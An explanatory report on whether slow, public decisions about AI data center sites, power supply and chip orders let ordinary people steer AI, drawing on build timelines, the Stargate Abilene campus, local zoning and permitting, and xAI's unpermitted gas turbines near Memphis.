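# Data center, power and chip commitments as the AI decisions most open to public deliberation

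## The argument that slow infrastructure decisions are where the public can steer AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) models run in data centers, buildings that hold thousands of computers and the equipment to power and cool them. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, put US companies' spending on this infrastructure at about three-quarters of a trillion dollars in 2026. According to Gallup figures in The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI’s advance?*, seven in ten Americans oppose a data center in their area, while 53 percent would oppose a nuclear plant nearby. Most of the dispute concerns electricity bills, water, noise and land. But some scholars and organizers also argue that decisions about AI sites and their power supply give ordinary people their best chance to influence AI itself, because these decisions are slow and public.

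### What a frontier model needs

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. To make one and offer it to customers, a company needs chips, a building to house them and electricity to run them. The chips are specialized processors that do huge numbers of calculations at the same time, and people in the field call the capacity they provide "compute". The industry calls very large computing sites hyperscale data centers. By December 2025, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia chips on more than 200 megawatts, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). The largest AI campuses draw a gigawatt or more, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

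Chips and servers account for the large majority of the cost of building an AI data center. Electricity is a small expense, generally less than a tenth of the center's annual revenue in the United States, but it is what companies most often have to wait for. A Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that anyone with power to plug a chip into will find demand, "whatever the power costs".

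Developers use compute to train models and to run them. Training adjusts billions of a model's internal numbers until the model does well on its training material. Running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference. The research group Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $4.1 billion on training and about $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. The training figure covers much more than the final run that produces a released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list the work that comes before that run: experiments at various scales, the generation of synthetic data, and whole models that companies never release.

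Much the same hardware can do both jobs, so a town that approves a data center is approving capacity, and the company decides later how to divide it. The company that builds the data center may not be the one that uses it. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX now rents some of its data center capacity to other developers, including Anthropic and Google.

### Who decides about models and who decides about sites

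A company's executives decide which AI models to train and when to release them, with no public hearing beforehand, and they can do so in weeks or months.

In 2026 the federal government intervened between AI developers and their customers, but it did so in private. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, lets developers volunteer a powerful model for up to 30 days of government review before they share it with other partners. It disclaims any mandatory licensing or permitting of AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which made them unavailable to the public. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats that step as the point when the scheme stopped being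 voluntary. Anthropic had Fable 5 back online about two weeks later (Bove 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). At the government's request, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, then released it widely on July 9.

The public saw none of the rules behind these moves. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that only a select group of companies would know the details, and the framework was still unpublished when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote about it on October 13. In the United States, then, a few companies and, lately, a few federal officials decide about frontier models. California, New York and Illinois have also begun to regulate developers, with laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating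 the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws. The public can learn more about a model through these laws but gets no vote on its release.

The developer of a gigawatt campus needs land, and usually a local council or county board has to approve a data center there. Gas turbines and heavy water use can require environmental permits. Supplying this much power involves the local utility and often the state's utility commission, which approves electricity rates, power plants and special supply contracts. The process takes years, and at several points someone outside the company can refuse permission. The journalist Lila Shroff, quoted in The Week, wrote in *The Atlantic* that opponents of AI may be unable to stop Anthropic from distributing Claude, but "they can raise concerns about new construction at a local city-council meeting".

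Chips are the exception because companies order them from designers such as Nvidia under private contracts, or develop their own, and no planning board reviews the orders.

### Four premises

Deliberation, in the sense used here, is an informed and inclusive exchange of reasons among affected people that feeds into a decision. It takes time, and it needs a decision-maker who is obliged to listen. The case for finding both in infrastructure rests on four premises:

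1. Companies commit to the physical inputs of AI over years.
2. These commitments pass through bodies that are open to the public.
3. The inputs limit which models companies can build and how widely people can use them.
4. A public body can turn its power to approve the inputs into influence over what AI does.

The public can steer AI through planning boards and utility commissions if all four premises hold. If one fails, the argument still supports a weaker conclusion.

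A project's lead time runs from the decision to build until the site is in use. The decision window, the part of that period in which a public body can still refuse, delay or change the project, can be far shorter. *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* (Ruddock, 2025) reports that developers in Tucson, Arizona, talked with county officials for more than a year about an Amazon data center, while a nondisclosure agreement kept the officials from revealing Amazon's involvement. Residents found out weeks before the county voted to rezone the land. *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics* (Tran, 2026) describes much the same in Hermantown, Minnesota, where city, county and utility officials discussed a Microsoft project for over a year without public notice. Both decisions were slow, but they were closed to the public for most of that time. Residents who hear of a project only in the last few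 weeks before a decision get little benefit from the year of talks that preceded it.

Decisions can also be open to the public and still change very little. Officials in Saline Township, Michigan, which has about 3,000 people, voted to reject a data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle. Schneier and Sanders recount that the developers sued, the township settled, and the project went ahead. Voters in Festus, Missouri, voted out every council member up for reelection who had approved a data center there. That project was also going ahead when The New Republic published *The AI Backlash Is an Opportunity for Democrats*.

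Even when a town's refusal holds, the developer may build elsewhere. The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the industry, warns of builders who cross town, county or state borders in search of weaker rules. If a campus goes up forty miles away on the same schedule, the town has decided how its own land is used but has had almost no influence on AI. A local veto gives the public leverage over AI only if it changes what developers do, not just where they build.

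Even if refusals did add up and compute ran short, companies would choose what to cut. They might drop a frivolous product or safety research. A shortage limits the amount of AI without giving the public any say over its kind. The argument therefore needs its fourth premise, that somebody can make a developer's permission to build depend on conditions about the models.

*The Compute Coalition* offers some support for the claim that governments have leverage over data center construction. Its financial model estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt US data center about $550 million, out of a lifetime value of roughly $10 billion. A doubling of electricity prices would cost the same site $441 million. The model's builders ask readers to trust its trends more than any single figure, but the trend suggests that a government able to speed up an approval has something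 valuable to trade. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that such governments will have considerable room to shape the bargain. Their examples of what to ask for are clean energy, grid investment and tax commitments, none of which affects what the chips compute.

The four premises could show that the public can influence AI through infrastructure, but the argument usually concludes that infrastructure is the public's best means of influence, or nearly its only one. That stronger conclusion depends on how closed the other routes are, and the record of 2026 is mixed. Three states have legislated on developers directly. The federal government took a frontier model off the market within days, far faster than any zoning fight could have affected it, but the public had no part in that intervention.

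### Who makes the argument

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, treats local opposition to data centers as a useful brake in *Democracy vs data centers* (2026), an essay for the opinion service Project Syndicate. She argues that Americans have had little influence over how companies train AI systems, which products they release or how they automate knowledge work, so the ability to challenge data centers is "one of the few forms of leverage they have" against the companies behind AI.

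Zhang adds two other benefits. One is avoiding waste, and much of the essay's evidence for it comes from China, where developers meet little institutional resistance. In 2022 the state planner launched a project called Eastern Data, Western Computing to move computing from the crowded eastern provinces to western regions with cheap land and energy. Many of the most valuable uses of AI need a fast response, so companies could not shift them to distant sites. Wind and solar power varied with the weather, and storage was expensive. Local governments kept subsidizing new projects anyway. According to estimates Zhang cites, some western data centers run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, and China reportedly canceled more than 100 projects between the start of 2024 and the middle of 2025. Zhang infers that delay imposes discipline, because developers who face opposition have to explain who will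 use a facility and what happens if the revenue never comes.

The comparison is more useful for understanding overbuilding than steering. Residents at a zoning hearing tend to ask about wells and electricity bills, and China's experience cannot show whether such questions would have exposed weak demand. Zhang also does not explain how delaying a building would change the way a company trains its models. The remaining benefit on the list, that slower adoption gives workers and institutions time to adapt, depends only on the premise that compute limits how widely people can use AI. Zhang concedes that opposition could go too far and leave the United States short of computing capacity.

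Astra Taylor, a writer, organizer and co-founder of the Debt Collective, and Saul Levin make a more openly political case in their May 2026 *Guardian* essay, "The fight against AI data centers isn't just about tech — it's about democracy". The Week quotes them arguing that neighbors who contest a building site can also be resisting "job-eating algorithms, distorting deep fakes and autonomous drone strikes".

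In Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), Holly Buck, a professor at the University at Buffalo, called a data center moratorium (a temporary legal pause on new permits or construction) a strategic blunder for the left that would likely concentrate wealth further. Buck would have governments regulate AI as a public utility. Astra Taylor replied in a Democracy Now! interview, *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance*. Taylor likes the idea of democratic governance but thinks pressure has to come first, because "you need to have leverage to have any kind of democratic control". In Taylor's view, people without money or access to the president can exert pressure only by disrupting something, and data centers are local chokepoints where neighbors of different parties can meet and disrupt AI's expansion. The two also disagree about ends. For Taylor, governing AI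 democratically includes the option of refusing it, in schools or at work, and Buck seems to Taylor to take its spread for granted.

The fourth premise can therefore be read in two ways. A public body can attach terms to an approval directly, or, as Taylor describes, blocked sites can change the political conversation, draw candidates' attention and eventually lead legislators to write the rules, even if no planning board mentions AI. The national moratorium bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would formally tie construction to regulation, allowing building to resume only after Congress had passed comprehensive AI legislation. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) describes a moratorium as the only leverage available, a stronger claim than Zhang's "one of the few."

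Taylor's version is harder to confirm or refute than the direct one, because almost any later AI law could count as its result. Schneier and Sanders suspect that the effect may be the opposite. They argue that companies can tolerate losing a fair share of their proposals, and that a public focused on building sites pays less attention to the companies' political spending and their plans to take over whole industries.

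### Three aims that often travel together

People who oppose the same data center may want different things. Some want to protect the host community from higher bills, dirty air, noise or dry wells. Others want to slow AI down. Still others want to influence which AI systems companies build, for what uses and with what safeguards.

Surveys show mixed motives for opposing data centers. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) reports that the most common worries in recent polling are environmental impact, cost and having a large facility nearby. But in the Rural Listening Project's survey of rural residents, three-quarters worried about AI's effect on the political process, compared with 68 percent who worried about local resources such as water. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes the sites as a proxy for citizens'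 feedback on AI itself.

The mixture of aims helps build a coalition but makes it harder to judge whether the coalition has won, because an outcome that serves one aim can do nothing for the others. Microsoft has pledged to turn down local tax breaks, pay for energy upgrades and cut its water use. If it keeps its word, host communities gain, but the company builds as much as before, perhaps faster because it faces less opposition. When a town's refusal sends a project to the next county, it protects the town but delays AI by a few months at most. A national moratorium could slow AI while leaving companies free to use their existing compute as they liked. A rule about what a data center's operator may run there would shape AI even if it delayed nothing.

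Moratoriums on data centers can have different aims. A researcher writing in Fortune (2026) found that some counties and cities with no zoning rules for data centers use short moratoriums as part of an effort to avoid or reduce local harms. The moratorium in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill is meant to force national legislation on AI.

Schneier and Sanders consider the local grievances legitimate and call opposition to data centers a starting point. To shape AI, they propose state regulation, a tax on AI computation and publicly controlled AI models, all of which would have to come from legislatures.

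## How long sites, power and chips take to commit

A company that wants a little more compute can get it almost immediately. Cloud providers rent out chips on demand, and Google Cloud asks for at most three days' notice. The premise that companies commit to AI's physical inputs over years applies to much larger quantities, and the wait grows with the quantity.

Epoch AI put numbers on this in 2025. For each scale of investment, it estimated what a developer would have to wait for and how long:

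| What the developer has to do | Value of its compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Substantially upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

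The estimate for very large sites is on the low side. Developers can save time by opening such campuses in phases and working on several buildings at once, but Meta's Hyperion campus still has an expected lead time of four to five years. Factories are slow partly because their machines take a long time to get and set up. Most come from the Dutch company ASML, which takes 12 to 18 months to deliver one, and the factory's owner then has to install it and learn to make chips on it with few defects.

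Epoch AI drew a rule of thumb from these figures that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. It expected this to slow the industry down. Nobody knows what a thousand times more compute would earn, so investors fund it in steps and look at the results of each before paying for the next. If each step takes longer than the last, both the results and the next round of funding come later. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was multiplying it by about 2.2 each year. That pace would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster of chips around 2030, but lengthening lead times would delay it to about 2035.

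Such a slowdown would give the public more time between steps to discuss the next one. But Epoch AI acknowledged that the effect might be much smaller, perhaps four extra months for each tenfold increase, and that a government willing to spend heavily could shorten the schedule.

### Growth since the forecast

The largest sites have so far grown faster than before. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers was doubling every nine months. Google held the data center record in August 2024 with computing power equal to about 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta's Prometheus campus held it in late May 2026 with the equivalent of 760,000. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana,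 which Anthropic uses, took the lead three times in between.

The seven-month figure comes from only ten observations, and each involves some guesswork about capacity and dates. When Epoch AI reran the analysis a thousand times with random errors added, most of the results showed growth of between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year.

The forecast could still turn out right. It covered all of a developer's compute, and the largest site can grow faster than that total if companies concentrate their chips. The record-setting sites of early 2026 were also well under way when the forecast appeared, so they are weak evidence of how investors will behave at the next step. A lull may have begun. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, SpaceX's campus in Tennessee, to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and no other site to exceed it by much until the second half of 2027. On the earlier trend, the record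 would be close to 3 million by mid-2027. Colossus 2 was still the world's largest site in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Two much larger campuses, each above 3 million, should bring the record back to the trend around the start of 2028.

Spending is still growing. Nvidia's data center revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, 110 percent more than a year earlier. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put worldwide spending on data centers in 2026 at almost $1 trillion. In the United States, investment in data centers, hardware and networking has doubled as a share of the economy during the AI boom, reaching 1.4 percent in the first quarter of 2026. But Epoch AI calculated in June that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would soon together be investing more cash than their operations bring in. If they need outside money for the next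 step, the investors' caution on which the forecast depends will matter more.

Growth at this rate can make a site much smaller relative to the largest ones between its local approval and its opening. Suppose a planning board approves a campus that would be the largest in the world if it opened that day. If construction takes two years and the trend continues, the campus will be about a tenth the size of the world's largest when it opens.

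### Measured build times

The best data on construction come from satellites. Epoch AI combines satellite images with permits and company statements to date three events at each site: when land clearing begins, when the site first operates, and when the whole campus can draw a gigawatt. A building with a finished roof still needs racks, wiring and cooling, so Epoch normally counts it as operational 150 days after the roof is finished. To estimate how much power a building can use, analysts identify and measure its cooling equipment, since chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Actual cooling capacity can be twice or half the model's estimate, though the estimates were almost exactly right in the two cases where analysts had a known figure to check against.

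With this method, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that the time from starting construction to reaching a gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. Some of these times were projections, including the one-year figure, which was xAI's own plan for Colossus 2. The same announcement's projected date for OpenAI's Abilene campus to cross a gigawatt was July 2026. At the end of that month, half its buildings were running and it had reached about 0.6 gigawatts.

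The first Colossus is the standard example of a fast build. xAI, which Elon Musk founded, finished it in 122 days in 2024, with more than 100,000 chips, when a project of that size typically took about two years. It was fast partly because the company did not wait for a permanent power supply. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, xAI brought in mobile gas generators and ran turbines before it had formal air permits. They consider the case too unusual to predict how long other sites will take. It is still a problem for the argument that infrastructure gives the public time, because a developer in enough of a hurry finished in four months without waiting for regulators.

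Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how long a 100-megawatt AI data center would take to go from project approval to first operation in different countries. The United Arab Emirates was fastest at 22 months, followed by the United States at 24, the United Kingdom at 34, South Korea at 40 and Germany at 42. Reaching full capacity takes roughly another year in each country. Each figure averages the times for two routes to power, one through the grid and one that starts with on-site generators.

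The American figure of 24 months is the most reliable, though it fits a state like Texas better than California. Among the US campuses that Epoch AI tracks, those with on-site power took an average of 13 months to open their first phase, and those on the grid took 25. Phillips-Robins and colleagues raised these averages to 18 and 30 months because waits for grid connections have lengthened and the tracked campuses may be unusually fast. The Emirati figure depends heavily on a single project and does not account for the war with Iran.

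These measurements start after most of the public decisions about a project are over, so they leave out the stage that matters most for public influence. The Carnegie comparison counts from "approval", which means that the developer already has all its major permits and knows where its power will come from. Epoch AI counts from when crews begin clearing land. Phillips-Robins and colleagues excluded the earlier search for land and permits because most of it happens out of public view and is hard to compare between countries. In Mumbai, the data center company Colt took six years from buying the land to opening a 100-megawatt site, which suggests how long the whole process can be.

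### The wait for power

Connecting a data center to power can take longer than constructing the building. Lovely (2026) reports in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* that the shell goes up in 18 to 24 months in most US markets, while the average wait for power is four years, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. The wait runs from the developer's first request to the utility until the utility can deliver the agreed supply. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, a 100-megawatt connection takes seven years on average.

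A table that Phillips-Robins and colleagues draw mainly from the International Energy Agency gives lower figures of one to three years for the United States as a whole and three years for California, but the same figure of up to seven years for Northern Virginia. The Netherlands has the longest queue, at up to ten years. National averages hide large differences between utilities, and a developer can often choose which utility to use.

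Little of the wait for a grid connection is time for public debate. The utility studies the load, plans new lines, orders equipment and builds, and regulators have to approve some of the work. Most manufacturers take two to four years to deliver large transformers. Developers can avoid part of the wait by generating power on site, which can let a data center open a year or more sooner.

A place in the queue to connect to the grid does not commit a developer to build. In April 2026, requests from large customers on the main Texas grid totaled about 410 gigawatts, roughly five times what the grid's power plants could generate. Texas will not quintuple its electricity use in the next few years, so many of these requests must be for projects that nobody will complete.

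### Stargate Abilene and the models released while it went up

Abilene is the best-documented large site and shows how these schedules fit together. It is the first campus of Stargate, the $500 billion program of OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. The developer Crusoe builds it, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the construction, and the energy research firm Cleanview lists the gas turbine orders. The table's right-hand column gives a model that OpenAI released around the same time.

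| Date | At the site | OpenAI release |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2024 | Crusoe starts clearing land for two buildings | GPT-4o |
| December 2024 | Crusoe completes the first building's shell and orders ten gas turbines | o1 |
| January 2025 | Crusoe applies for an air permit for on-site power; OpenAI and its partners announce Stargate | o3-mini |
| June 2025 | Oracle delivers the first racks of chips; Crusoe orders 19 more turbines | o3-pro |
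| August–September 2025 | Building 1 becomes fully operational, with 127,000 H100-equivalents | GPT-5 |
| November 2025 | Clearing begins next door for an expansion | GPT-5.1 |
| December 2025 | Building 2 brings the total to 255,000 | GPT-5.2 |
| July 2026 | Four buildings are running, with 509,000; the other four have roofs | GPT-5.6 |

Oracle said in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings. Epoch AI estimates that the last two began operating around November 1, bringing the campus to just over a million H100-equivalents at a capital cost of $31.2 billion. The whole project took 29 months and finished a few months after the expected mid-2026 completion date given in Data Center Dynamics' *Crusoe begins construction on second phase of Abilene, Texas data center campus*.

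Sources give different build times even for the first phase. Crusoe (2025) announced that it had powered up the first two buildings within a year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues count 13 months. Epoch AI counts until a building is fully operational, which gives 16 months for the first and 19 for the second. Any claim about how fast companies build needs a note of which event it refers to.

When Crusoe's crews arrived, GPT-4o was OpenAI's newest model. Before the first building was fully running, the company had released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and then GPT-5. A council discussing the chips' use in early 2024 could have asked about the models of the day, but the chips would mostly run models that OpenAI had yet to make. A site takes long enough for people to discuss it, but the models they discuss will be old by the time it opens. Terms about AI would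 therefore have to be general enough to apply to systems that nobody has yet described.

The council might not have known whose models the site would be used for. According to Data Center Dynamics, the original plan was for Oracle to lease the site and pass it on to Microsoft for OpenAI's use. xAI built the first Colossus data center to train its Grok 3 model, but Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the data center's user.

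OpenAI had also planned to enlarge Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts. By April 2026 it had decided to put that capacity elsewhere, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Crews had been clearing the land since November 2025. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* notes that Nvidia and Meta were reportedly interested in the site before Microsoft acquired it, and that its two buildings should open in September and November 2027. OpenAI was able to leave after work had started, but Abilene is still getting the additional data center.

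The expansion also shows that the same amount of power can support very different amounts of computing. The eight original buildings supply 824 megawatts to computing equipment that provides about 1.02 million H100-equivalents. Microsoft's two buildings will supply 672 megawatts and, with Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, should provide 1.48 million. They would provide nearly 80 percent more computing per megawatt, on neighboring land and about a year later. Across the industry, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, more slowly than the record for computing capacity. If a public body caps a site's electricity, its computing capacity can still rise each time the owner installs more efficient chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume in their financial model that owners replace chips every four years.

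OpenAI's six other American sites are on longer schedules. Construction began between the summer of 2025 and early 2026, and Epoch AI expects five of the sites to be complete at the end of 2028, about three years after they started. It gives no completion date for the sixth, a much smaller site in Lordstown, Ohio. Together with Abilene, the six would hold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, as much AI compute as existed in the world at the end of 2025. By April 2026 it was too late to stop any of them before construction, although most of the buildings and nearly all of the chips were still to come.

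### Chip orders

AI companies get chips through a chain of private contracts. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic often rents from a cloud company, which buys the chips from a designer, most often Nvidia. Nvidia has other companies make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, produces the silicon, other suppliers provide memory and substrates (the small layered boards that connect a chip to the rest of the machine), and specialist firms package the parts together.

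These suppliers need time and money to add production lines, and they want assurance that someone will buy the output. Nvidia gives them that assurance through purchase commitments, which are contracts to buy components over the coming years. A supplier may also reserve a production line, or a share of its output, for one customer.

Under an agreement that Nvidia announced on November 17, 2026, Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of chip substrates, plans to expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than three and a half times the present level. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, and the added capacity should be available in the third quarter of 2028. The two companies have thus planned the supply of a single chip component nearly two years ahead, while many of the data centers that will use the chips have not yet come before a planning board.

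Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers total $540 billion, more than four times its revenue for the quarter, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* that commitments for memory alone had reached $160 billion in August.

AI developers make long commitments too. In November 2025 Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Epoch AI estimates that building and equipping a gigawatt data center costs about the same amount, though the price of renting capacity is not directly comparable to the cost of building it. Under the same deal, Nvidia was to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, and Anthropic would work with Nvidia on future chips.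 Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) reported concern that such arrangements are circular, because a supplier that finances its customers can make demand look stronger than it is.

Some promises in the deal are firmer than others. Anthropic "will purchase" a stated amount, while the two investors may put in "up to" a set limit, with no minimum. The Kinsus dates are also only targets. The most important clauses set out what a company owes if it cancels, and outsiders seldom see them.

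Federal export rules restrict where some of the chips may go, and shareholders learn the totals once a quarter, but no planning board or utility commission reviews the contracts. A new chip factory in the United States can face a federal environmental review, a process that took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018. But the review would examine only the factory and its surroundings, and it would not apply to the new Kinsus line, which is in Taiwan. Chip commitments therefore take years, as the argument assumes, but they do not pass through bodies open to the public, which it also assumes.

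The private orders also affect later public decisions. By the time a planning board meets in 2028 to consider a new campus, suppliers will have expanded their factories to make the chips for it, and Nvidia and its customers will have strong reasons to find somewhere to install them. The board can keep the chips out of its own town but cannot cancel the order by itself.

### What is left to refuse when the public first hears

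How much of a project's lead time falls within the decision window depends on when people find out about the project. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say in explaining their method that a data center developer usually announces a project only once it has a permit. People who first learn of a project from such an announcement hear about it after the main decision has been made.

Others hear a little sooner, as Tucson's residents did, a few weeks before the rezoning vote. A project takes roughly four years to reach full capacity, assuming a year of private talks, 24 months from approval to first operation, and another 12 to full capacity. Six weeks' notice before the vote is about 3 percent of that time, and six months' notice is an eighth. Tucson may not be typical. The construction times are for a site a tenth the size of a gigawatt campus, but larger sites generally take longer to build,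 which would make these shares smaller.

A board that refuses an AI data center at its first hearing wastes very little of the developer's money, because almost all of it is still uncommitted. Land accounts for about 1 percent of the capital cost, and permit fees for less. Chips and other computing equipment make up 70 to 80 percent, and they usually arrive at the end.

For the same reason, the developer can easily go elsewhere. An industry operator told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that companies generally seek permits at several sites at once, and that specialist firms often handle the permitting and then sell the approved sites to technology companies. The permit lets its holder build but does not require it to. A town may therefore spend months debating a campus that is one of several candidates, while the company chooses among them in private.

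Developers build large campuses in stages, which can leave later chances to intervene. When OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate in January 2025, Crusoe had finished one shell at Abilene and was only then applying for its air permit. Six of the eight buildings, with three-quarters of the eventual capacity, belonged to a second phase that started later. A public body's power to stop a later phase depends on what it first approved. If the first vote covered the full campus, residents may have little left to decide except permits for particular equipment.

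Developers sometimes spend money before they have those permits. Crusoe ordered its first ten turbines a month before it applied for permission to run them at Abilene. The order may not have been very risky, because manufacturers quote waits of two to three years or more for large turbines, and a company that was denied a permit could probably have used them at another site or sold them.

The firmest commitments in this record are thus often for equipment, such as chips and turbines, that can go to whichever site is ready first. Companies can more easily drop a commitment to a site, at least until it has buildings on it. OpenAI gave up its Abilene expansion after crews had begun clearing the land, and developers in Texas have asked for far more power than they can ever use. A planning board has authority only within its own boundary, so it decides about the site, which is the part of the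 project that the company can most easily replace.

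## Local zoning, permits and moratoria

A planning board can refuse a site only if the law gives it a decision to make. In the United States, the states hold the power to regulate land use and delegate most of it to cities, counties and towns, so procedures vary widely. A developer that needs every local and environmental approval goes through roughly these steps. The times are typical for a project without organized opposition.

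| Step | Who decides | Grounds | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option on the land | Landowner and developer, in private | Price and terms | Months, sometimes years |
| Rezoning | Elected council or county board, on a planning commission's advice | Fit with the local land-use plan; public health, safety and welfare | 3–12 months |
| Special-use permit, instead of a rezoning or after one | Council, planning commission or zoning board | Standards in the zoning code, such as noise, traffic and distance from homes | 2–6 months |
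| Notice and public hearing, before either vote | The body that will vote or advise | Anyone may speak; members need not follow what they hear | Notice often 10–30 days ahead |
| Site plan review | Planning staff or planning board | Technical rules on drainage, access, height and so on | 1–6 months |
| Air permit | State or local air agency | Federal and state pollution limits | A few months; up to a year for a major source |
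| Water and wetland permits | State agency; Army Corps of Engineers for many wetlands | Effects on water supply, water quality and habitat | Weeks for routine stormwater cover; a year or more for large wetland losses |
| Appeal | Usually a court | Errors of law or procedure; a decision without a reasonable basis | Often 30 days to file; a year or more to resolve |

An option gives the developer the right to buy land at a set price by a set date, and it costs a small fraction of that price. It is a private contract, so the developer doesn't have to tell the neighbors about it.

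The public usually gets involved when a hearing is announced, and what the hearing can change depends on which approval the developer has requested. A council that rezones land is making law, and courts will generally uphold a refusal that has some reasonable connection to land use. A board has less discretion over a special-use permit because the zoning code already accepts the use in principle. If the board turns down an applicant who meets the written standards, it needs evidence to defend that decision in court. An air agency has even less discretion. It generally has to issue the permit if the equipment will stay within the pollution limits, however many people object.

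All of these grounds concern the land and its surroundings. Residents can bring up deepfakes or lost jobs at a rezoning hearing, and council members may consider those concerns without saying so. But if a board cited deepfakes as its reason for denying a special-use permit, the developer would have a stronger case on appeal.

Lawsuits can overturn a local vote, whether it approved or rejected a project. The developers who sued Saline Township accused it of exclusionary zoning, because Michigan law bars townships from entirely excluding a land use for which there is a demonstrated need. Residents can sue too. In August 2025 a Virginia judge voided Prince William County's December 2023 rezoning for the Digital Gateway, a data center complex planned for about 2,100 acres, because the county had not properly advertised the hearing in newspapers.

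### Building by right

A developer whose plans already fit the zoning can build "by right", without a rezoning or special-use permit. Staff or a planning board check the plans against the code and must approve them if they comply. No elected official votes on whether to allow the data center.

Many zoning codes do not mention data centers, so someone has to decide which of the listed uses a data center resembles, and that ruling can decide whether a project is allowed. After TeraWulf proposed a data center at a former coal plant in Lansing, New York, the town board drafted a moratorium on most large developments while it rewrote its code. According to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Lansing Board Withdraws Ordinance That Would Have Stalled TeraWulf Data Center* (2025), the board dropped the proposal unanimously on November 19, 2025, without discussion or explanation. In December, the town's zoning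 board narrowly ruled that the project could qualify as "general processing", a permitted use in the industrial district, overturning an earlier interpretation that had blocked it. *TeraWulf data center clears zoning hurdle in Lansing* (2025) reported that most speakers opposed the project and that their testimony lasted for hours. Their arguments about whether Lansing should have a data center went beyond the board's task, which was to interpret "general processing".

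Some places no longer allow data centers by right. Loudoun County, in Northern Virginia, allowed them by right in several districts until March 2025, when its board began to require a hearing and a vote on each new one. In September 2026, the planning commission in neighboring Prince William County recommended ending by-right development, according to Urbano (2026), in *Data Centers*, a weekly newsletter on local rules. The same week, North Little Rock, Arkansas, defined data center campuses in its code, limited them to one type of industrial zone and required a permit for each.

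Changes to local rules seldom affect projects already under way. In most states, a developer who holds a valid permit and has spent money in reliance on it gains a vested right to finish under the old rules. A county that has allowed data centers by right for years may therefore have no control over much of its future construction.

### xAI's gas turbines

Under the federal Clean Air Act, a company needs an air permit before it starts to build a major new source of pollution, and the public can comment on a draft of the permit. xAI installed equipment at its sites around Memphis, Tennessee, before it had the permits.

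xAI ran gas turbines at the first Colossus data center from 2024 and applied in January 2025 for a permit covering 15 of them. That spring the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law firm, counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs it had commissioned. The Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, held that turbines on site for less than 364 days did not need a permit. The law center disagreed, and in June it gave notice that it intended to sue on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organization. On July 2 the department issued a permit for 15 turbines. By then Colossus had been running for about a year, and xAI had trained and released Grok 3.

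xAI then did much the same across the state line. To power Colossus 2 it installed turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, where state regulators also treated them as temporary and let them run without a permit. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a new turbine rule that, on the law center's reading, ended any such exemption. Mississippi's permit board approved 41 turbines for the site in March, and the NAACP sued in April over those that had been running without a permit.

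The process produced public hearings, a legal record and enforceable limits on pollution. But it failed as a check on whether and when xAI could compute, because local and state officials accepted the company's view that it could start before the process was finished. Other developers have reason to try the same. Delay costs so much that a company may gain by starting early even if it expects a penalty.

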